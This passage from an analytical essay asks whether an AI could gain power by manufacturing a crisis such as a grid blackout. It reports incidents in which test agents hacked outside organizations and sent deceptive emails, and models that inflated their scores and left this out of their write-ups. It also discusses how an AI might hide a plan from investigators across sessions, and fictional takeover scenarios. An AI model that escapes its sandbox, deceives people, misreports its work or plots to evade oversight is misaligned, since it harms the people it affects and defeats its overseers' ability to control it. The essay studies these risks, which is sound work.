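Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. That is hard to reconcile with the first row, because at his leak rate 1,000 people would take about 173 years to reach an even chance of exposure. His conclusion fits the theories he wanted to test better, such as a faked moon landing, which would have involved far more people.

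The paper also drew heavy criticism. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* reports that the writer Martin Robbins found a basic mathematical error in it. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic argued that without the flawed equations only a standard probability curve remained, and that the values Grimes put into it were "completely unsupportable". The economist Richard Tol added that proper statistical methods for changing probabilities had existed since 1972. Keeping the number of people fixed, as the table does, avoids the problem that arises when that number changes. It doesn't fix the leak rate, which comes from three conspiracies that all became public. The table shows how much the results depend on that rate.

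A conspiracy can also succeed before anybody exposes it. *Do conspiracies tend to fail* discusses the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspirators need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. That was enough for the officers at Mukden, but it would not be enough for the grid assistant, because the company could still disconnect it years later.

The formula covers only exposure by people who talk and leaves out investigators. It therefore wrongly gives an AI that acts alone, with no human accomplices (*N* = 0), no chance of exposure, however long it waits. Investigators are the greater danger to an AI, and several recent incidents show how they work.

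### How companies traced their own agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using language models to separate real warnings from noise in its security records. It had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and AI tools reconstructed their sequence in hours instead of the usual days and distinguished real damage from decoy activity.

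Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agents used. It had reported the incident to law enforcement, and according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

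On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI had already seen several signs that something was wrong. According to its technical report on the incident, its agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff correctly traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents overloaded the service, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

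Another alert came on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI computer and the same outside account in its own investigation. The two companies identified the culprit within a day by combining their records, which had not been enough separately.

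Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI stopped the work involving that family of models by 23 July and all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Its teams are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the system running, much as the 5% threshold would. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew by then what to look for, and the staff on call in June had found the right source and let it run.

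After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within two days it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs such tests, had left the connection open.

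Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer if OpenAI's case had not prompted Anthropic to look. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular later found a similar case, in which OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test.

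The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident of its own after unusual data transfers left its systems on 28 July. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it (AISI, 2026). Investigators then found that agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. Some had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that one of the models was Claude Mythos 5 and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

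These cases support only limited conclusions, partly because they include only incidents that somebody discovered. The agents were trying to complete tests and had no plan to gain authority from an emergency. Some of OpenAI's models tried to alter their own outputs to deceive automatic graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. An AI with more to hide might take more care.

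On the other hand, a blackout would attract far more attention than a break-in that the victim doesn't notice. Anthropic's cases stayed hidden for up to three months partly because nobody was looking for a culprit. An AI can't rely on that if its plan requires people to notice an emergency.

### Investigating an AI suspect

Unlike Yoon, an AI that caused a blackout might leave no accomplices to question, but it would probably leave a more complete record of what it did. Developers and their customers often keep what a model reads and writes, and the commands it sends. The reasoning a model writes out is becoming weaker evidence, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Records of actions are still useful, especially when someone other than the AI keeps them.

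The grid assistant helps to maintain the outage record, so the company shouldn't trust that record alone. The company also shouldn't ask the assistant to analyze the blackout. The meters at each substation and the records of neighboring grids are better evidence. Hugging Face's logs similarly helped to explain what had happened at OpenAI.

Investigators can also experiment on copies of an AI, which they can't do with a general. They can put a copy in the situation the original faced and repeat the test many times. In the British test, agents misbehaved in about 8% of runs. If a suspect model misbehaved at the same rate, 50 reruns would have about a 99% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once.

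Rare behavior is much harder to reproduce. If a model would cause a crisis in only one of 10,000 similar situations, 1,000 reruns would probably show nothing. The reruns also have to recreate the original conditions accurately. OpenAI found that running its models with the software and instructions used in its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during a test. A copy running under the wrong instructions could therefore behave well even if the original model caused the crisis. And if a copy did cause a crisis in a rerun, that would show only that the model tends to act this way, which might be true of other suspects as well.

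Questioning copies has similar limits. Investigators can ask the same question in a thousand fresh conversations, and a copy with no record of the earlier ones can't adjust its story to match them. But a copy may know nothing about what another copy did. The answers also aren't independent, though Grimes's model would treat them as if they were. If one copy hides the truth, the others probably will too, so a thousand denials may provide little more evidence than one.

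An AI with copies also has more to lose if it is identified. A criminal court punishes only the people it convicts, but OpenAI shut down a whole family of models and stopped training and using the models derived from the main model. An AI whose goals depend on its copies staying in use would therefore risk losing all the copies by causing one crisis.

Given all this, a 50% chance of escaping identification seems too high for an AI that runs on its developer's or customer's computers and causes a disaster big enough for several organizations to investigate. It may be too low for an AI running on computers that nobody monitors. Such an AI would leave fewer records and be harder to switch off, but it would lack the grid assistant's main advantage, which is that people already trust the assistant and have a rule for giving it control.

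## Planning and acting over months

The worked example assumes that the AI makes no mistakes of its own, but a manufactured crisis would give it plenty of time to make some. The grid assistant might need weeks to learn how engineers apply the emergency rules and to prepare both a fault and a false account of its cause. The blackout might last a day, and the company would decide about automatic control within hours. But the inquiry could take months, and engineers could take back control at any time afterwards.

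The assistant would get most of its feedback late. It couldn't find out whether its explanation of what caused the crisis was convincing until investigators tested it, and by then any change to the explanation would look suspicious.

### The arithmetic of dependent steps

If a plan has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole plan succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

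| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An AI is much more likely to finish a long task if it notices and repairs its errors. If it gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs half of those errors before they do any harm, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 90%, the same as if it got only 0.1% of steps wrong and repaired none.

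A programmer who breaks something often finds out within minutes, when a test fails, and can restore the previous version. An AI manufacturing a crisis couldn't undo a blackout or take back a warning that engineers had already read. Trying to repair a mistake may also leave another record for investigators to find.

A few public steps can therefore reduce a plan's chance of success more than a long preparation does. Suppose the assistant has 90 private steps, each 99.9% reliable after repairs, and ten public steps, each 90% reliable, that it can't repair. It would complete the private steps 91% of the time but the whole plan only 32% of the time. A fallback for each public step would help, unless the first failure put people on their guard.

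The AI's incentive to attempt a crisis also depends on whether its mistakes expose it. In the worked example, the weaker AI would gain by attempting a crisis if complying is worth less to it than about 11% of the value of lasting control. Suppose it also has only a 37% chance of carrying out its own part correctly. The threshold falls to under 3% if every mistake exposes the AI, but stays at 11% if mistakes stop the plan without anybody noticing, because the AI then loses only time.

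### How METR measures task horizons

The task horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times paid professionals as they attempt a large set of tasks. It then has an AI agent try each task six times, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

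A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's chance of success on a two-hour task can also be far from 50%, depending on the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

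METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. METR doesn't count a set of separate problems as one long task, so solving 1,000 one-hour math problems shows a horizon of one hour. Its long tasks are meant to resemble debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

METR published its newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

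Horizons this long are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

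The November update added longer tasks, but the figures for how long tasks take humans are still a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in those figures could make horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as one work week could then be anywhere from two days to more than two weeks.

### From a work week to several months

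A 50% chance of success may be enough for a coding task that somebody will check, but an AI that risks being shut down would want better odds. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a way to convert between success rates. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Such an agent with a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks would have a success rate of 80% on tasks of about 13 hours, 90% on tasks of six hours and 99% on tasks of 35 minutes.

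The same rule gives this agent about a 0.02% chance of completing a project that would take a person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. But METR fits a different curve, which falls more slowly for long tasks. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR found for an earlier model, that curve gives the agent about a 7% chance. Ord found that both curves fitted the 2025 data about equally well, so results on short tasks are a poor guide to success on a plan lasting months.

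Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the horizon curve can't establish this. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length, and the easy ones make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer. Agents can therefore appear to grow more reliable during a task even if their chance of failing at any moment stays constant throughout each one.

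Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a task become harder when the task is longer. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The task was artificial, and much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. Still, an AI that handles each part of a crisis plan well in isolation might handle those parts worse when carrying out the whole plan. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise found that agents became more likely to fail as they went on, and that their performance could collapse within 16 steps when they directed themselves.

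In a crisis plan that lasts six months, the assistant would spend most of the time waiting, and its own part might take a skilled person only a week or two. That is close to the time horizon of current models, at least for work that resembles programming. But METR's tasks hardly test waiting. With the set it used in the spring, about 1,000 runs would in theory have taken about a day, so the results can't show whether an agent would remember months later why it had done something.

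### Projects without quick feedback

AI systems do much worse at real work than at METR's original tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Two months later OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

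Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. OpenAI's real horizon is about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

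A crisis plan would be more like this messy work than like a self-contained programming task. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check an answer and hard when success is unclear or takes months to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

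Results on office work are similar. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a later round with newer models and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

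Researchers have also given agents whole projects. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of a paper that its human authors had not yet published. They did all the engineering without help, but those authors graded the results and rejected both. Six days is a long run for an agent, and the agents fell short because of the quality of their research rather than a failure to keep going.

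### The Epoch AI research test

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether an AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that described it. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, but no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run experiments and decide when to stop.

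On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated what they had done. When they were making little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

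This habit could ruin a long plan. If the grid assistant overstates in its notes how much the engineers trust it, a later session that relies on those notes may start a blackout too early. The models in Epoch's test recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, so the mistake wasn't simply one of judgment. But a session that sees only the final write-up couldn't know that the scores were inflated.

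Some newer models knew about the human method from their training and still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly, although the method works. An AI planning a crisis would face the same problem with much less feedback, because it could not easily cause several blackouts to find out whether a disappointing result was bad luck.

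The test is harder than planning a crisis in one important way. It required something new, which was compared with the work of successful researchers, while the officers at Mukden planned their crisis without inventing anything.

### Keeping a plan across sessions, copies and new versions

A language model usually starts each session with only what it learned in training and whatever text the session provides. So unlike a person, who would normally remember a plot months later, an AI would lose its plan between sessions unless it had stored it somewhere.

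An AI can keep a goal over months more easily than a plan. The goal comes from training, so every copy of the grid assistant tends to favor a low number of recorded outages, and ending a session doesn't change that. To continue a plot in June, the assistant would also have to know which fault it had prepared and what it had already told the engineers, and training wouldn't supply those details.

The grid assistant could keep notes, but people might notice them, as OpenAI's staff noticed some of the messages its agents left for one another. Nobody stopped the agents then, so discovery doesn't always end a plan. But the grid assistant's notes would be far more incriminating than messages about a test.

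Without notes, each session would have to work out the plan again, which is possible if the plan is simple enough. For example, every copy might conclude that it should recommend automatic control whenever a storm is coming, and the copies would then act alike without communicating. They could exploit a crisis this way, but they couldn't maintain a false story through an inquiry, because a copy can't stay consistent with statements it doesn't know about.

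An AI can also work out only a limited amount without leaving a trace, though more than researchers expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. Its 50% horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. That might be enough to decide to withhold a warning about a fault, but it is far too short to plan a whole crisis in one go, so an AI would have to spread the planning over many sessions and store the results.

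Suppose an AI needs 200 sessions to carry out a plan. If it has a 1% chance of losing track of the plan in each session, it will keep track through all 200 only 13% of the time. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the plan to an engineer in each session, an engineer will find out 18% of the time. These figures assume the sessions are independent, but if the AI doesn't reveal the plan in the first 50, it probably won't in the next 150 either, unless its situation changes.

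Replacement by a newer model is a more serious threat to the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at that pace a plan lasting a year would pass through four or five models. Some customers keep older models for longer, and a power company might well be one of them. But if it upgraded, the new assistant would inherit the notes but might not share the goal, and it might report the plan.

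Whether a successor shares the goal depends on how its developers train it. If the power company trains the next assistant on the same outage record, that assistant may also come to favor a low number of recorded outages, and could continue the plot without any loyalty to its predecessor. If the company instead rewards fewer actual outages, the plot probably ends. The old assistant can't be sure which will happen, and it would also have to care about results that come after it is replaced. The prospect of replacement may give it a reason to hurry, but hurrying won't shorten the inquiry.

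Different models working together would also have to recognize one another's intentions and expect one another to keep quiet, without an engineer noticing. Christiano's account of coordinated takeover implies that each model would do better to behave well if it expected the others to report it.

### How temporary these limits may be

The strongest reason to think AI systems will soon be able to carry out such plans is the speed of progress. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days (about 4.3 months) from 2023 onwards, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The latest doubling time is shorter still, at 3.6 months.

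If that continues, the 50% horizon will grow from a work week of 40 hours to a work year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, by the summer of 2028. AI would reach an 80% success rate on year-long tasks about seven months later, if the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, the 50% horizon would reach a work year in early 2030.

Measurement errors hardly change this conclusion. If current horizon estimates are 2.3 times too high, the date moves by about four months. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But tenfold increases aren't equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) shows that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Going from a week to a year could be harder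 still.

People who expected slower progress have a poor record. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too low. The researchers who measured GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning had not expected a 30-minute horizon for such reasoning until the end of the decade. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow from about tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, as developers became less able to increase the share of their computing spent on reinforcement learning (training by reward), but a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

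Models are also getting better at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR now rates the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Even a 33-fold gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work would mean a delay of only about 18 months if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months.

Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish. An AI's ability to plan a crisis is especially hard to measure because nobody can safely run the full test.

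Faster progress also makes some of the continuity problems worse. A six-month inquiry run by people will still take about six months, but developers may replace their models more often. By the time the grid assistant can carry out a year-long plan, the company may no longer keep any assistant for a year.

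## Whether an AI able to do this could seize power directly

An AI would have to be very capable to predict officials, hide its part in a disaster and keep a plan going for months. The second premise of the redundancy argument is that such an AI could also take power without anyone's permission, and the third is that it would do better by taking power directly. Whether these premises hold depends on what seizing power involves. Writers on AI takeover have proposed several routes, some of which require abilities that an AI wouldn't need to manufacture a crisis.

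### Four routes to direct seizure

Most accounts of how an AI could seize power begin with it securing computers, because it can't keep power if people can switch it off. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would need a "headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers, make plans and build equipment. They might use money, promises or threats to get people to rent one for them. Or they might stay on a company's servers and pretend to still be doing the company's work.

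But controlling computers isn't the same as controlling a country. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, describes a fictional AI, U3, that takes over its developer's data centers so thoroughly that people would need nearly six months to undo the damage. Even then, submarines and fighter jets are still a threat to U3.

The force would come from military systems. Karnofsky thinks people may put AIs in charge of drones, aircraft and other weapons for ordinary reasons, and that those AIs could then defend some territory fairly easily. AIs without that access could try to disable or take over equipment by hacking, or make a deal with a government that has an army. An AI that already operates the drones has much less to do than one that has to break in, but it would partly be keeping authority that people had given it.

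The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the classic version of a takeover through new technology. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary for an online reading group, researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be harmless and escapes human control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI do this: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of everyone else in the world.

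An AI might also win by numbers, without being much smarter than a person. Karnofsky supposes that developers use 10³⁰ operations to train an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power that trained the AI could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. This workforce would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. It could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

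The result is very sensitive to how much compute training takes. If training took 10²⁷ operations and running a copy took the same compute as before, the calculation would give about 300,000 copies, the size of a large company rather than a large country. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs cooperate against people. He leaves aside why they would, because he wants to show only that they could win.

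According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, think that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity. It could copy itself almost instantly, whereas raising a human to adulthood takes about 20 years, and it could think faster and work around the clock. If they are right, the second premise holds for AIs well short of superintelligence. But we can't tell from these advantages how long an AI would take to gain control of armies and power stations. According to Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

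### Where the abilities overlap

The crisis plan and direct seizure draw on many of the same abilities, but they need them to different degrees and at different times.

| | Gaining power from a manufactured crisis | Seizing power directly |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting people | The AI must foresee who will get new authority | The AI must foresee who will discover or resist it |
| Concealment | Has to last through the inquiry and beyond | Has to last until the attack begins |
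| Doing damage | Enough to cause an emergency | Enough to defeat or deter armed resistance |
| People's trust | Needed, so that the authority goes to the AI | Useful for access beforehand |
| Safety from shutdown | Useful | Essential |
| Help from other AIs | Optional | Essential if the AI relies on numbers |
| Keeping industry running | People go on doing it | The AI must force people to do it, or replace them |

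The two plans overlap most during preparation. An AI that could secretly prepare a blackout for months might also be able to set up a secret headquarters. The plans have much less in common once people start to resist. The grid assistant might manage everything in the middle column and still be unable to stop a technician from unplugging it while a police officer guards the door.

Seizing power directly would also mean facing far more opposition. To gain from a blackout, the assistant has to outwit one company and whoever investigates, but to have a superpower in Bostrom's sense, it would have to outdo the rest of the world combined. Bostrom thinks that even human intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, given patience, good coordination and no opponents. So opponents are the main reason seizing power is hard, and the crisis plan is attractive because it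 turns some of them into helpers.

None of this would hinder an AI that was far better than people at everything. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would find some other way to act even if people secured the internet and every laboratory that could make something dangerous. The AI might start a religion, for example, or do something nobody had thought of. It adds that any channel through which the AI could do good would also let it do harm.

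The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that much more intelligence would necessarily bring much more power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes his point that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom suggests that a supercomputer is to a person as a person is to a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. If Davis is right, his point weakens the second premise more than the crisis plan, because an AI that manufactures a crisis uses power that governments and companies already have, while an AI that seizes power directly has to supply its own.

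### A disease that makes people depend on AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that manufactures a crisis. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from Galvanic, the company that built it. Its instances then gather money and human helpers. Within months, its main worry is that somebody will build a rival. It sabotages other companies' AI projects, but it can't reach some military laboratories.

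A contagious virus that Sable designed then spreads from a research institute in San Francisco. It seems to cause a mild cold, but people who catch it develop cancer about a month later. The authorities arrest a researcher, who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested. Each patient needs a personalized cure, which a smaller version of Sable can propose after an hour's analysis, so people devote every AI chip in the world to running it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population is dead, and resistance to automation has disappeared because there are so many jobs to fill. Factories later start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

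If all 8 billion people needed a cure, the analysis would take one copy of the AI more than 900,000 years, or a million copies working without a break about 11 months. In the story, the cancers come back despite treatment, so the demand for computing continues.

Sable could not have got these things by attacking openly. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Sable doesn't kill everyone, because it couldn't survive without people to maintain the data centers. It also doesn't make itself superintelligent straight away, because it isn't sure that a smarter version would keep its goals. An open attack would also reveal Sable while armies and rival laboratories were still intact. The disease brings it chips and robots, and people keep cooperating to save their own lives.

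If the story is coherent, Sable is a counterexample to the second premise, because it can cause a worldwide emergency and avoid the blame but can't yet rule by force. The story is consistent with the third premise, because once Sable is superintelligent, it stops relying on people and has no further use for a crisis.

The plot also avoids two problems the grid assistant would have. Most emergencies end, and people may then want their authority back, but this one lasts for years. And the emergency resources go to Sable rather than another system because companies and the public already use versions of Sable everywhere.

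The plan's weak point is that AI might be blamed for the outbreak. The arrested researcher says that an AI gave him the idea. The records contain repeated warnings against it from his own model, but a frightened government might act before checking them. In RAND's exercises, officials and analysts wanted to disconnect suspect machines before they knew who was responsible. If real officials responded to such an outbreak by taking AI out of medicine and biology, Sable would have lost computing power by causing the plague.

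Astral Codex Ten objects instead that Sable doesn't need the plague, even though it can't seize power, because people would give it what it wants anyway. The reviewer worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies gradually hand the economy to a misaligned AI because doing so is profitable. Whether a gradual handover would satisfy Sable depends on how soon a rival might appear, since an AI with competitors a few months behind might not have time to complete it.

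The review also objects that Sable becomes dangerous overnight through an invented technique that makes it smarter the more chips it runs on. A video version of the story drops this technique. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario*, which compares the video with the book, says the video's Sable runs as many separate copies instead of one huge mind, and suggests that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. That makes the AI more believable, but it doesn't make the public's response to the plague any more likely.

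### A war that weakens both sides

U3, the AI in Clymer's story, is much stronger than Sable is when Sable causes the plague. It controls its developer's data centers, runs inside those of several governments and has a weapon that could destroy modern society. It has no interest in waiting for presidents and chief executives to put it in charge of armies and companies. They might eventually do so, but they decide slowly, and rival AIs grow stronger every day. In that respect the story is consistent with the redundancy argument, since an AI this capable finds consent too slow to be worth seeking.

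U3 still manufactures a crisis. It expects to beat what would be left of the world's armed forces, but their missiles could destroy its bases before it had built up its own industry. So before attacking, it tricks the United States and China into a war by planting false evidence that each is about to strike and then forging an order to fire. In two weeks both countries use up most of their conventional long-range missiles. When they later find U3's bases, they have few left to fire at them.

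U3 hoped the war would become a full nuclear exchange, but national security officials are suspicious of how the fighting began, and it doesn't escalate that far. The story doesn't explain why an AI that needs chips and factories would want a nuclear war. Even the conventional war destroys data centers in China, where U3 has been running. And when U3's diseases start killing people, the two enemies quickly sign an emergency treaty. Setting them against each other has left them with fewer weapons, but it hasn't stopped them from cooperating.

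The war weakens U3's opponents but leads nobody to give U3 authority, whereas Sable's plague works by making people want an AI's help. A crisis that only weakens opponents doesn't depend on two of the four links in the worked example, receiving authority and keeping it. It also requires secrecy for a much shorter time. The officials' suspicions would have seriously threatened an AI that hoped to be running their ministries a year later, but U3 attacks within weeks. The officers at Mukden also needed secrecy only briefly.

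A single crisis can both remove threats to an AI and gain it resources. Sable's disease kills a disproportionate number of AI researchers, who might have caught Sable or built a rival, and also wins Sable the world's chips.

U3's own diseases are harder to classify. Once they have killed a fifth of the world's population, U3 reveals itself and offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. Russia accepts, while the United States and China ignore the offer and keep fighting. Because Russia surrenders under duress, it seems better to call this direct seizure than a grant of authority. The comparison with Sable suggests that concealment matters a lot when an AI wants cooperation. People everywhere devote their chips to Sable because they think it is curing them. U3 offers real cures, but governments know it caused the diseases, and only some of them surrender.

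Neither story is evidence that an AI is likely to behave this way. Clymer calls his a nightmare and "not a prediction", and writes that his guesses about the details are probably far off. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only how theirs ends. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, a very strong program, where you can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves. The plague is one of the details they don't claim to predict, so even readers who accept their prediction have no particular reason to expect a manufactured crisis.

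A story can show that a series of steps has no obvious contradiction, but not how often the steps would happen in that order, because the author decides what the officials do. In Clymer's story, an officer checks the codes on a forged order, finds them correct and approves the strike. If the officer had called a colleague, the war might not have started.

### Abilities that arrive separately

The simplest objection to the second premise is that an AI's abilities need not improve together. *Superintelligence 8* notes that AIs might have very different skill profiles.

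Cotra makes a related distinction in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence between AI research and AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. For each, she defines three milestones by what would happen if people stopped working. At "adequacy", AIs could just barely keep making progress on their own. At "parity", losing the people would slow progress less than losing the AIs. At "supremacy", work would go faster without people. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that, then supremacy within another year. Production comes later because it needs robots and a very wide range of practical skills.

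Cotra thinks that by the end of this process, every country would depend on a fully automated military and AIs could take over trivially. The second premise would then hold for practically any AI system that could get the others to join in. But AIs might spend years with superhuman research skills and no army, and some might be able to manufacture a crisis well before the process ends.

Defenders of the redundancy argument can reply that one ability tends to lead to others. In Bostrom's account, an AI that is very good at AI research could use that ability to give itself the social skills it lacks. Cotra expects AIs that have reached research supremacy to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from much less data than today's systems need. After that, the remaining work would mostly be deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines.

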